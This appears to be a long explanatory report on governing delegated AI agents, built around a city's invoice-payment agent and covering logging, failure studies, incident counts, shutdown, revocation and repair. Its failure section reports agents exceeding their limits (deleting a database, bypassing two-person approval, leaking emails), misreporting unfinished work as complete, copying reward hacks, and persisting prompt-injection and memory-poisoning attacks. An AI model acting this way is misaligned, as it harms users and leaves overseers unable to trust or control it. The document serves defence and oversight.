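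A more detailed log can prove more, but it can also do more damage if it leaks. A city's invoices include the home addresses and bank accounts of self-employed plumbers. An invoice for a child's taxi to a special school reveals private information about the child. The invoice agent reads 10,000 of these documents a year, and copying them all into a log would create a second archive of sensitive material.

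Brömme recommends keeping sensitive content in the organisation's own controlled storage and placing only hashes outside it. For independent records, Zhao suggests collecting only the fields that the decision rule needs. For example, to check that an officer approves every payment, the bank needs the draft, the amount, the account and the release, but not the invoice. Sello encrypts its receipts, but anyone can read in its public log which service signed each one and which token it belongs to, so an outsider could count how often a particular agent used a particular bank.

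An auditor may still need to read a few entries. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, each entry has its own decryption key, so an auditor investigating three payments gets three keys and can't read the rest. The other entries stay protected only while the organisation controls which keys it hands over. The software derives the keys for a whole batch of entries from a single key, and if a court orders the organisation to surrender that key, the recipient can read the entire batch.

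Deletion dates involve a similar trade-off, and public records laws may require a city to keep documents that it would otherwise have to delete under privacy rules. For invoice 2304, the city could keep the seven fields and a hash of the invoice file for several years, and delete the file itself much sooner. If the street-lighting firm says after that that its invoice was for €2,150, the city can no longer check the file. But the firm can send its own copy, and if the hash matches, both sides know that it is the file the agent received.

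## How delegated agents fail

Good records can show the city what happened in one disputed run. To learn what tends to go wrong, it needs evidence from many runs, both in laboratories and in real use. Researchers in a laboratory can repeat a run and change one detail at a time, but the users and the stakes are artificial. Real incidents involve actual losses, but they mostly become public through a news story or an annoyed user's post, and nobody counts the runs that went well.

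A run can fail when a timeout leads to a duplicate payment. An agent can also take in false information, do more than its principal asked, report work it didn't do, or copy another agent's cheating.

### False information that the agent keeps

An agent can make mistakes by saving false information in its memory, even when nothing it reads contains a hidden instruction. Suppose an email in the accounts mailbox wrongly says that the paving firm's prices rose by 5% in November. If the agent saves the new price, a run in January may treat it as fact. The city's policy check would still use the price in the order, but an agent that only advises staff has no such check.

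In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in March with OpenClaw. In the version they used, the periodic check, called the heartbeat, ran inside the user's conversation, so the model could later draw on anything the agent had read in the background, even if the user never saw it. When the agent copied a claim into its memory file, the claim could lose its source and reappear as the agent's own knowledge.

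The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network whose members are mostly AI agents, to avoid exposing other people's agents to false posts. They planted misinformation on nine topics. Three posts recommended software versions with known security holes, three promoted fictional financial services with a hidden flaw, and three cited academic papers that don't exist. Five OpenClaw agents read the posts during a heartbeat and then received a related question from a user. All five ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had different personalities, from bold to sceptical. The researchers used the same model to judge whether each answer followed the false advice, and checked a sample of the results by hand.

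In the first test, the agents got the question in the same session. Comments that all agreed with the post misled the agents more than a moderator's name on it did. When the post had both, the bold agent gave a misleading answer 61% of the time and the sceptical agent 17%. Web search access didn't change the bold agent's rate. An agent could decide not to search, or search and still trust the post.

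The second test measured whether agents saved false claims to memory and used them later. Agents never saved the claims if the user didn't ask them to save anything. They saved them in 27% of cases after a casual request to jot down anything interesting, and in 91% after an explicit request to review the session and save useful findings. The researchers then asked their question in a new session. After the explicit request, the false claim shaped the answer 76% of the time, or 42% if the agent could search the web. These percentages are consistent with 45 trials per condition, one for each agent and topic, so they are fairly rough.

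In the first two tests, the researchers sent the agent straight to the false post. In the third, it browsed a feed in which one post in 20 was false. Even after the explicit request, agents saved the claim in only 29% of cases, and it shaped later answers in 18%, or 11% with web search. These lower figures are probably a better guide to ordinary use than the 61%, 91% and 76%, although an attacker who can write to the agent's mailbox doesn't need the agent to come across one false post among 20.

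These results all come from the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026, running one fairly small model. In February, OpenClaw's developers proposed removing uneventful heartbeats from the session's history. Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the underlying problem, because background text can still reach the model alongside the user's conversation. Starting a fresh session for each heartbeat would prevent that, but the text could still reach the model through memory files. The researchers also suggest recording the source of every memory, though they tested none of their remedies. Labelling outside text as untrusted and telling the model not to obey it would do little here, because the false posts contain no instructions.

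### Instructions that outlive the attack

An attacker can also use prompt injection to make an agent store an instruction. The agent reads the injected text once, in an email, web page or document it opens for a legitimate task, and writes the instruction to one of two files that many personal agents can edit. These are the memory file, which the harness adds to the model's instructions in each new session, and the list of tasks that the agent carries out at each heartbeat. The agent might then send out private data every half hour while its owner sleeps, without further action by the attacker.

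*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published in October, presents a benchmark for such attacks. It covers 12 kinds of personal-assistant work, including banking, email and code review. Thirty attacks target scheduled tasks, 36 target memory, and 35 act immediately, for comparison. The researchers ran five models in Nanobot, a small open-source agent similar to OpenClaw. After each attack they started five new sessions with no attacker present, and an ordinary program checked whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. The table gives the results as a share of all attacks of each type.

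| Model | Agent stored a scheduled task | Agent carried it out in the fifth later run | Agent stored a memory | Agent acted on it in the fifth later session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 3% | 8% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 10% | 22% | 17% |
| GLM-5 | 40% | 33% | 25% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 50% | 47% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 70% | 67% | 42% |

The models varied greatly in whether they stored the instruction. Once it was in the memory file, most of them acted on it, nearly as often in the fifth session as in the first. With scheduled tasks, they did so because the prompt that wakes Nanobot tells it to carry out each listed task without asking for confirmation. GLM-5 resisted the stored instructions best. It never questioned the memory file, but when following a note would have sent data to an unfamiliar address, it asked the user to confirm and skipped the step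 if nobody did.

Xu and colleagues tried three defences. General advice to treat stored text with caution cut the share of scheduled tasks that GLM-5 stored from 40% to 3%, but Qwen3 stored slightly more of them than before. After the researchers told the agents that they could inspect and correct their own files, no agent deleted or changed a planted entry unprompted in the five later sessions. Labelling the files as untrusted reduced how often agents stored an instruction but made little difference to whether they obeyed one already there. All three defences reach the model as text, and the model may still follow the planted instruction instead.

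Software outside the model could do better, for instance by blocking an agent from editing its own schedule, though the researchers didn't test that. The city can do this easily, because its invoice agent doesn't need permission to edit its prompt, memory or schedule.

The memory results probably overstate the danger in daily use, because each later session repeated a question on the same topic as the planted note. Newer versions of all five models have also come out. But attacks of this type can still reach real products. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out a user's data without the user clicking on the malicious content. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists this case as a demonstration rather than a harm because nobody documented a customer loss.

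### Doing more than the principal asked

An agent overreaches when it takes an action that its tools allow but its principal never asked for, such as renewing a document-signing subscription. This can happen without an attacker, although a pushy stranger can also cause it.

An agent can seek approval for a drastic step from somebody with no authority to give it. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents email accounts, a chat server and nearly full control of a virtual machine each. One researcher told an agent called Ash a made-up password and later asked it to delete the email that mentioned the password. She was not Ash's owner. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting the mail account, checked with her again, and wiped its own mail set-up, which its owner then had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on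 the provider's website.

In another case, a researcher who owned none of the agents claimed to be in a hurry and asked Ash for a list of recent emails. Ash sent him the senders and subjects of 124 messages, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. A different agent refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email, but when the researcher asked for the email, the agent sent the full email, including the number.

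The agents also refused some requests, such as one to help fake an email's sender. The study shows that these failures can happen but not how often they do, because twenty people were trying to cause them and one success was enough to demonstrate a failure. Messages from people, rather than schedules, triggered most of the agents' actions.

In September, Matt Robb, a Toronto man who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent him a message from Robb's account saying "Yep, I'm here!", according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026).

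After Meta looked into the case, Robb explained that he had given permission without realising it. Muse had drafted a message template that included the pickup address, and he had ticked "allow always" instead of "allow one time", according to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*. He thought he was approving one message and expected Muse to check with him later, but he had authorised it to send the address to everyone who made an offer. On another occasion, Muse proposed a price $100 below Robb's minimum, an error that Meta acknowledged, according to Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*. An approval screen that names the address and everyone who will receive it would have helped with the first problem. A price limit in ordinary software would have prevented the second.

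Two incidents from 2025 show how credentials and instructions can fail to limit an agent. Amazon's programming agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems and took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of this incident on press coverage, not on a statement from Amazon. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a business founder's live database. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to make none, but the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's access still allowed deletion.

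An agent can also cause damage while trying to follow its instructions. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports on a developer who asked Claude Code to repair copies of his files and leave the originals alone. One test folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but pointed to the originals. While clearing the folder, the agent followed the links and deleted about 48,000 original files in under two minutes. The story's only source is a Reddit post that has since been deleted.

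Wang and colleagues examined 695 public incidents and sorted them into 12 types of failure. Every type occurred both when people took part in each step and when the agent worked alone, but people could do less about the failures when the agent had more autonomy. Some of the harm from agents working alone reached people who had never used the agent, like the Amazon customers in China, and some could not be undone.

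### Reports of work the agent didn't do

The agent that deleted the database and the one that deleted the 48,000 files both promptly acknowledged the deletions. An unattended run is harder to supervise when the agent wrongly reports that everything went well.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested in the laboratory whether agents overstate how much they have reviewed. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to check a billing service for security problems, and to report what they had covered. Each set was short enough for the model to take in at once, and nothing prevented the agent from opening every file. The researchers compared each report with the log of what the agent had opened, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

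By this generous standard, agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. The report was misleading in 80% of those incomplete runs, claiming a full review in 53% and failing to mention the gap in 28%. Depending on the model, the share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% to 96%. Overall, more than half of all runs ended with a misleading report.

These reports also hid real problems. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. In a separate test, agents that had to share the work with helper agents covered more files, but most of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

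If the invoice agent opened 31 invoices and reported 40, comparing its report with the mail server's count would reveal the discrepancy, but a more detailed summary from the agent would not.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines a related failure, in which an agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. In 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, agents failed 1,730 tasks. They claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures in the airline and retail conversations, but in only 3% of those in the telecom conversations. This may be because the simulated telecom customer could check the result independently. Advani cautions that more tests of this kind are needed to establish the cause, because the telecom tasks differ in other ways too.

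Other models did poorly at judging from the transcript whether the agent had succeeded. Advani scored five of them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and none got above 0.65 on these conversations, even with the full task description. They gave too much weight to confident closing sentences, which are typical of false successes. A simple statistical program that counts words and phrases reached 0.83, but it had learned from conversations with known outcomes, so the city would first need a few hundred checked runs of its own.

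*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Smyth and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. In about 23% of the episodes where the agent departed from what the developer wanted, it reported its own work inaccurately. This is a share of those episodes, not of all sessions. Session logs also don't capture everything. An agent may have done the work somewhere the log doesn't cover, or the developer may have left before it finished.

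A recurring message can also contain invented facts. One Meta employee had Muse send him regular updates on tides and weather for fishing. In November, an update included two bank balances, though he had never given Muse any bank details. He feared that they belonged to another customer, and couldn't tell from the message whether they were made up. Meta told Reuters that many such messages were hallucinations, meaning text the model had made up, and that it had already fixed many of them, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*.

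### Cheating that spreads between agents

Organisations often have one agent check another. The agents can share blind spots, and if they can see each other's work, they can also pick up rule-breaking methods from each other.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in November with 20,111 agents and six leading models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The only way to pass was to write code tailored to the test, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

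When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's submission from the last round and marked it as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Every cheater in the first experiment wrote its own code rather than pasting in a teammate's.

To test why agents copied the cheat, Vaid changed only its label. Agents were much more likely to copy it when the record marked it as accepted than when it was unlabelled or marked as rejected. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so agents seem to treat the label as permission. Copying probably stayed high because the cheat also provided a method. Every honest program failed the faulty test, and the teammate's code was the only example that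 passed.

The experiment closest to everyday practice added an AI reviewer that read each program. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the rejected cheats went on to cheat. Vaid takes this as evidence that rejection offers little protection. The 34% alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because 33% of agents in an earlier team experiment cheated in the first round, when they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced that to a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the tests would be accepted. The results from changing the label on a cheat are better evidence, because they compare agents that saw the same cheat.

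These results suggest that a reviewing agent should both block bad work and keep it out of other agents' sight, since a rejected example left in a shared file can still teach them the method. What the automatic check accepts also matters. If one copy of the invoice agent avoided the manager's approval by splitting a large debt into two drafts, and noted in a shared file that both went through, the next copy would have a working example that the system appears to have approved. Nobody has tested this with payments, but it has the same structure as Vaid's experiment.

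Other results suggest how to contain the problem:

- In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. This favours starting each run in a new session.
- When one cheater worked among honest agents, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A warning from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, cut this to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. Once the record had accepted the cheat, however, 82% cheated despite a warning.
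- In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted cheater was enough to start the spread, and the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models, so a city should test the models it is considering. All of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments on programming problems with one broken test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. How often cheats arise and spread among agents at work is unknown.

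### How often agents fail

Nobody knows how often delegated agents fail in real use, because public sources count only some of the failures and don't report the total number of runs.

Public incident databases probably miss many agent failures. Wang and colleagues took their 695 cases from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, both of which rely largely on press reports. They compared 20 AIAAIC entries and 16 AI Incident Database entries with "agent" in the title and found only six incidents in both. If incidents entered the two collections independently, this overlap would imply about 53 such incidents (20 × 16 ÷ 6), of which the two together list 30. The true total is probably higher, because well-known cases tend to appear in both, which makes the coverage look more complete than it is. The 695 cases also include chatbots that mostly talk, so only some involve systems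 that resemble a delegated agent.

Kumar and colleagues at the software company Anaconda compiled a registry of 487 agent-related events from 17 kinds of source. In 92 of them an agent failed with no attacker involved, and 87 of those caused real harm. Another 285 were demonstrations or reports of weaknesses by researchers, and only five of those involved harm. The share of harmful cases in the registry therefore depends mostly on how many researchers publish their findings. Among the records where an AI system acted, harm occurred in 54% of cases with fully autonomous systems and 8% of cases with systems that needed approval. The researchers warn against using this difference to estimate how much safer approval makes agents, because the cases reached the registry by different routes and nobody knows how many systems of each type are running without trouble.

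The security company Cyera made a similar count in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. It reviewed more than 7,200 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and confirmed 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm with no outside attacker. Cyera sells protection against such incidents, so it has an interest in defining them broadly, but that is no reason to doubt that the 188 cases happened.

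Surveys produce much larger numbers. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (April 2026), 53% of organisations reported that agents had exceeded their permissions, and 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey. The same month, the Alliance published another survey, with Token Security, in which two thirds of organisations reported an agent-related incident over the last year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*. The two estimates, 47% and about 66%, are for much the same thing, so the wording of the questions or the choice of respondents must matter a good deal.

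Even an accurate survey of this kind is little help in estimating the risk of a single run. Suppose that 53% of organisations have had an agent exceed its permissions, and that each organisation had the same number of runs. That implies a violation in about one run in 130 if each had 100 runs, or about one in 13,000 if each had 10,000. The survey is consistent with both rates, and a city deciding whether to let an agent run every morning would want to know which is closer.

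Failures also go unreported. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the databases record harms only once they are public, that organisations worry about their reputations, and that subtler failures stay inside the company that found them. In the Muse case, Reuters saw more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by the agent, many of them in a feedback group for Meta's staff. No outside database could have included them before that. Meta called the examples "isolated incidents". That could be true, given more than 10 million downloads, but the posts can't settle it because most users don't post in Meta's feedback group. Some failures aren't recorded anywhere, because an owner whose agent falsely reports success may not know there is a problem until someone such as a supplier raises it.

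Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. The group ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI systems. Sharing would teach organisations about causes, but it wouldn't by itself show how often incidents happen. NASA has run a voluntary reporting system for aviation for decades, and Kumar and colleagues note that NASA itself says the reports can't show this. To work out a rate, organisations would also have to publish how many runs their agents made and how they checked those runs.

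## Stopping an agent and repairing the damage

Nobody knows how often the city's invoice agent will fail, so the city should work out in advance how to stop it and repair any damage. To stop the agent, the city has to end its run and withdraw the authority it runs under, so that nothing else can use that authority.

OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave a valid token at another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't halt work already under way. If the city only ends the invoice run, the document-reading agent may carry on with its own token. Revoking only the token leaves the harness running, and the bank still has every draft it accepted earlier.

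Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out how little an operator can conclude from the usual signs that an agent has stopped:

| Sign | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges a cancellation | The service accepted the request or tried to cancel | Work that has already started, or moved to another service, may finish |
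| The agent's program exits | That one program has ended | Queued messages, timers and other agents may still act |
| The login server revokes a token | That token no longer works wherever services check with the server | Tokens derived from it may still work, and requests already accepted may go ahead |

In a small simulation without real services, a controller shut down a task that had already scheduled an action. The action still took place in two runs where the controller only cancelled the task, and in one where it only withdrew the authority at its source. The action failed when the service had also blocked anything based on the old authority.

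Stop buttons can be unreliable. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, and none reliably prevented further effects after a pause, cancellation or timeout.

### An incident with the invoice agent

Suppose an update to the city's order system starts renumbering old delivery notes on Sunday night, one batch at a time. The city identifies each payment by supplier, invoice and delivery note, so a paid invoice with a renumbered note looks unpaid. On Monday the agent drafts payments for 40 new invoices and 12 that the city has already paid, and the payments officer releases all 52.

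On Tuesday the agent finds more old invoices, and at 06:22 it requests its 60th draft. The policy check allows no more than 60 in a run, so it blocks the 61st and alerts the accounts manager at home. The bank has confirmed 59 drafts, 24 of them repeats. The bank hasn't replied to the 60th request, for €2,400 to a paving firm.

The manager first pauses the schedule, which prevents Wednesday's run but may not end today's. Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments*, the documentation for scheduling agents that companies build on its platform, explains that sessions already running continue after a pause and that people can still start the agent by hand. She therefore ends today's run separately, keeps its transcript and tells her colleagues not to start another.

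Next she revokes the agent's permission to create drafts, following OpenAI's advice to revoke the narrowest authority that could do more harm. Shutting down the broker that issues the agent's credentials would also work, but it would stop every other agent in the city. The agent's current token lasts until 06:30, and a bank that checks only the token's signature won't detect the revocation before then, so she also asks the bank to block the agent.

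Stopping a shared agent takes more care. If the planning office uses the same document reader as the invoice agent, disabling the reader would interrupt planning. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing a single delegation, so that an agent keeps working as long as somebody else still authorises it. Zhu and Wang add that the planning office must authorise each of the reader's remaining jobs. Otherwise the reader could finish a job for the invoice agent simply because it is still allowed to run.

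The manager then compares the bank's list of drafts with the city's log. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends recording how long the revocation took to spread and what the agent completed in the meantime. If the revocation took longer than the organisation's stated limit, a person should take over the incident.

### What can still be done about each effect

As Zhou and Zhang explain, what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. By 06:40 the manager has payments at four stages:

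| State | In the incident | What the city can do |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet submitted | 4 new invoices the agent hadn't reached | Ending the run and revoking the permission is enough |
| Submitted, outcome unknown | The €2,400 request | Ask the bank, and keep the amount reserved |
| Completed and reversible | 24 repeat drafts | Delete them before the officer releases them |
| Completed and irreversible | 12 repeat payments that left on Monday | Ask for the money back or deduct it from later invoices |

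*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an action completely. The organisation must have a full record of the previous state, it must be able to restore that state without anybody else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A released payment doesn't meet these conditions because the money is in somebody else's account. If the agent had uploaded the invoice for a child's taxi to an outside website, deleting the file wouldn't undo the disclosure once somebody had read it.

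Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools that agents can use by how reversible their effects are. They put 333 in the lowest class, which covers read-only tools, and 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible class. They drafted these labels with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI suggestions, 75 matched the draft and 67 moved to a less reversible class, so the draft may understate how much an agent can't undo.

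Undoing an agent's actions can also cause damage. In tests on files and databases, restoring the earlier state could erase legitimate changes made since. If a city restored Sunday's backup of its order system, it would lose the deliveries that staff entered on Monday.

Undoing an agent's action usually requires preparation, because nobody can rebuild a deleted database without a copy. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore has each tool save whatever an undo would need before acting. It treats external email and payments as impossible to undo and holds them back until other agents' potentially conflicting work is final. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offer any way to roll back.

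### When the outcome is unknown

Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item. The agent sends the order, the request times out, and the principal revokes the permission. The revocation blocks a second attempt, but nobody knows whether the first order went through.

Revoking an agent's authority can remove its easiest way of finding out whether an order went through. If the order had an idempotency key, the agent could have resent it and received the result of the first attempt, but it can no longer send anything. A person has to ask the seller, or the principal needs a separate read-only credential that remains valid after the revocation.

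If it is unclear whether an agent's order went through, the allowance for the item should stay reserved until somebody finds out, as with any payment that times out. But if nobody ever finds out, the principal may end up without the item. The remedy depends on the service, since some can cancel a request, recognise a duplicate or report what happened, while others can do only part of this. An organisation that lets an agent buy things unattended should prefer sellers that report the status of an order.

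The €2,400 draft isn't on the bank's list at 06:40, but the request may be waiting in a queue where nothing checks the token again. The manager asks the bank to confirm that it has rejected the request, and until then the policy check blocks any other payment for that invoice. Zhu and Wang's method likewise returns "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, and it never counts a timeout as a successful shutdown.

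A service can avoid much of this trouble by checking the agent's authority when it makes each change. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested whether models would check for themselves. The prompt stated the authorisation rule, but when an approval disappeared without notice, all five models mostly completed the task anyway, even when they had a tool that would have shown the approval was gone. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised changes by the GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models, and fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

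A service that checks authority itself can stop an agent even if the model doesn't notice that it has lost approval. In a set of software tasks, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish code after losing approval. An ordinary service accepted all 12 attempts, while a service that checked authority as it published accepted none. In 11 of the 12 cases, the agents then published to a test system that they had separate permission to use. In speed tests, a check of this kind added less than a millisecond on average.

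### Compensation and restart

A compensating action makes up for an effect that nobody can undo, as a refund does for a payment. Database researchers developed the idea into the saga, a long task divided into small steps, each with a matching operation that offsets it. A travel booking can be a saga in which cancelling the hotel compensates for booking it.

Agents complicate this because they choose their steps as they go, so a programmer can't write a matching operation for every sequence. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to choose each compensating operation and its details, and a model can get either wrong. The city has just stopped its agent for making the wrong payments, so a clerk should handle the refunds.

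The clerk finds the payments by searching for every one since Sunday whose delivery note has a new number. This works only if the records link each payment to the documents behind it, as *Always-On Agents* recommends. The city can deduct the money from a regular supplier's next invoice, but a plumber who came once has to send it back and may have spent it. Zhou and Zhang point out that a refund can't reverse a disclosure and doesn't stop an agent from repeating the purchase through a different tool.

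Before restarting the agent, the city has its software match the new delivery note numbers to the old ones. The manager then restores the agent's permission and starts one run by hand while the schedule stays paused. Under Anthropic's rules, a schedule keeps its existing version of the agent, so a corrected prompt takes effect only when somebody moves the schedule to the new version.

Anthropic's scheduler doesn't make up missed runs either. If the city resumes on Thursday, the agent will find 84 invoices waiting, four left over from Tuesday and 40 each from Wednesday and Thursday. The manager will have to raise the limit of 60 for that morning, or the agent will stop again.

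### When a schedule should stop by itself

The limit of 60 stopped the agent on Tuesday but let Monday's 52 drafts through. A limit based on the number of invoices waiting would have worked better. Monday's mail contained 40 invoices, so the 12 extra drafts would have stood out before the officer released them, and Thursday's backlog wouldn't have triggered a false alarm.

Repeated failure is a good reason to suspend a schedule. If runs fail independently 1% of the time, two failures in a row will happen by chance about once in 40 years. A second failure in a row therefore almost certainly means that something has broken, and suspending the agent that morning would cut a ten-day episode to two days.

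An expired connection justifies a longer wait before shutdown, because the owner can often fix it in a minute. According to Anthropic, Claude Code allows 72 hours to restore a lost GitHub connection, and the task resumes by itself if the owner reconnects in that time. A daily 06:00 job whose connection expired at 07:00 on Monday would miss three runs before the task turned off on Thursday. That may be fine for a code review, but the accounts office would want an alert after the first missed run.

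Cost limits may apply only to single runs. Anthropic's scheduled deployments can cap each run at, say, $20, and a run pauses when it reaches the cap. An agent that cost $19 every morning would never reach it and would cost $4,750 over 250 runs, so the city also needs an annual limit. Other warning signs include sudden spikes in tool calls and unusually large downloads, according to a security researcher in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

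OpenAI advises limiting automatic responses to measures that people have approved beforehand and whose effects are well bounded, and having people judge serious or ambiguous incidents. Pausing the invoice agent fits this advice because the effect is to delay some payments by a day, but automatically reversing payments wouldn't.

A suspended schedule also has to alert somebody. If the owner of an Anthropic scheduled deployment deletes its agent, the next trigger permanently closes the schedule without adding a failed run to the history, so a person who checks only for failed runs would miss the closure.

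### Approving again, and expiry dates

People approve an agent based on the circumstances at the time. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something changed, such as when somebody rewrote an approved script or tightened the policy.

The same can happen slowly to a standing task. The accounts manager approved the invoice agent in March with a particular model, tools and payment rules. The city could list their versions in the grant and have the broker stop issuing credentials when one changes, until she approves the agent again.

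The type of change determines what she should check. For a new model, the office can rerun 600 past invoices with known correct answers. For an updated tool, she needs to know what the update added. OpenAI warns that a read-only connector may gain the ability to change data, and recommends keeping the new function off until its owner has reviewed it. If the city lowers the threshold for a manager's approval from €5,000 to €3,000, the agent should follow the new rule from the next run. These checks would have missed the renumbered delivery notes if the system's supplier hadn't announced the update, so the automatic limits are still necessary.

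An expiry date stops a scheduled task unless somebody decides to continue it. This helps with changes that nobody notices, such as an owner who has moved on or a report that nobody reads any more. The invoice agent's grant ends on 31 December, so suppliers would go unpaid in January if the manager forgot to renew it over the holidays. The end of February, with a reminder a month earlier, would be better. The renewal request should include the past year's error rate and a list of changes, or it will become one more prompt that people accept without reading.

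When the city no longer needs the agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials, remove it from every access list and give its files to a new owner. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a revoked agent may still have its registration and its trust relationships with other services, which somebody could later misuse.

### How prepared organisations are

*From Adoption to Accountability* (2026), a two-page white paper from Market Connections, reports that 29% of US federal agencies "have a documented kill switch procedure" for shutting agents down. It also reports that 8% have a defined framework for responding to incidents, while 89% require logs of all AI actions.

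The figures come from a March survey of more than 200 technology executives across government, according to Government Executive's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (2026). The executives answered for their agencies, and several may work at the same one, so 29% of respondents isn't necessarily 29% of agencies. ServiceNow, a software company, sponsored the survey and sells the kind of single platform for managing agents that the paper recommends. Government Executive discloses that its parent company owns Market Connections.

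The 29% with a shutdown procedure also includes agencies that have no agents. In the same survey, 22% were running a pilot and 15% had at least partly implemented agents, 37% in total. Even if every agency with a procedure were among that 37%, 8 percentage points, or about a fifth of the agencies with agents, would have no procedure. The true share could be much higher, but the paper doesn't break the answers down.

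Other surveys suggest that the answers depend heavily on the question. Market Connections found that 84% of agencies use documented escalation policies. MeriTalk reported a survey of 100 federal IT decision-makers in which 94% called their organisations prepared on security and oversight, but only 35% had defined human review or escalation. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey Finds Federal Agentic AI Trust Gap* reports that 22% of 105 federal IT and security decision-makers said their organisations hadn't settled who is accountable when an agent causes an incident. Such an agency may have a written procedure but nobody with the authority to use it.

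Banks seem to be no further ahead. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, an interviewee, Chabria, says that even an existing kill switch isn't a control unless it has been tested in production.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a test called a stand-down drill. The organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to every system and is doing nothing. The article calls for testing agents together if they work together, because individual tests can miss what they do as a group.

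The city could hold such a drill twice a year with a batch of invented invoices. One person stops the run halfway and revokes its permission. A colleague then checks the bank's log for any drafts that arrived afterwards and tries the old token to see whether it still works. The accounts manager's deputy should do the drill at least once, since a real incident may happen while the manager is on holiday.

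## Buying, paying and contracting

The invoice agent only prepares payments for things that city staff have already ordered. An agent that does the buying itself must also give the shop and the bank proof that the buyer authorised the specific purchase, because neither knows what the agent is permitted to do. Without that proof, the buyer could later deny authorising the purchase, and the shop or the bank may have to bear the loss.

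Payment systems usually assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, as the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* notes. Google announced this open protocol for purchases by agents, known as AP2, in September 2025. When an agent makes the purchase, the shop needs another way to establish what the buyer agreed to. The buyer can confirm each purchase or sign a set of limits beforehand.

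### A buyer who confirms each purchase

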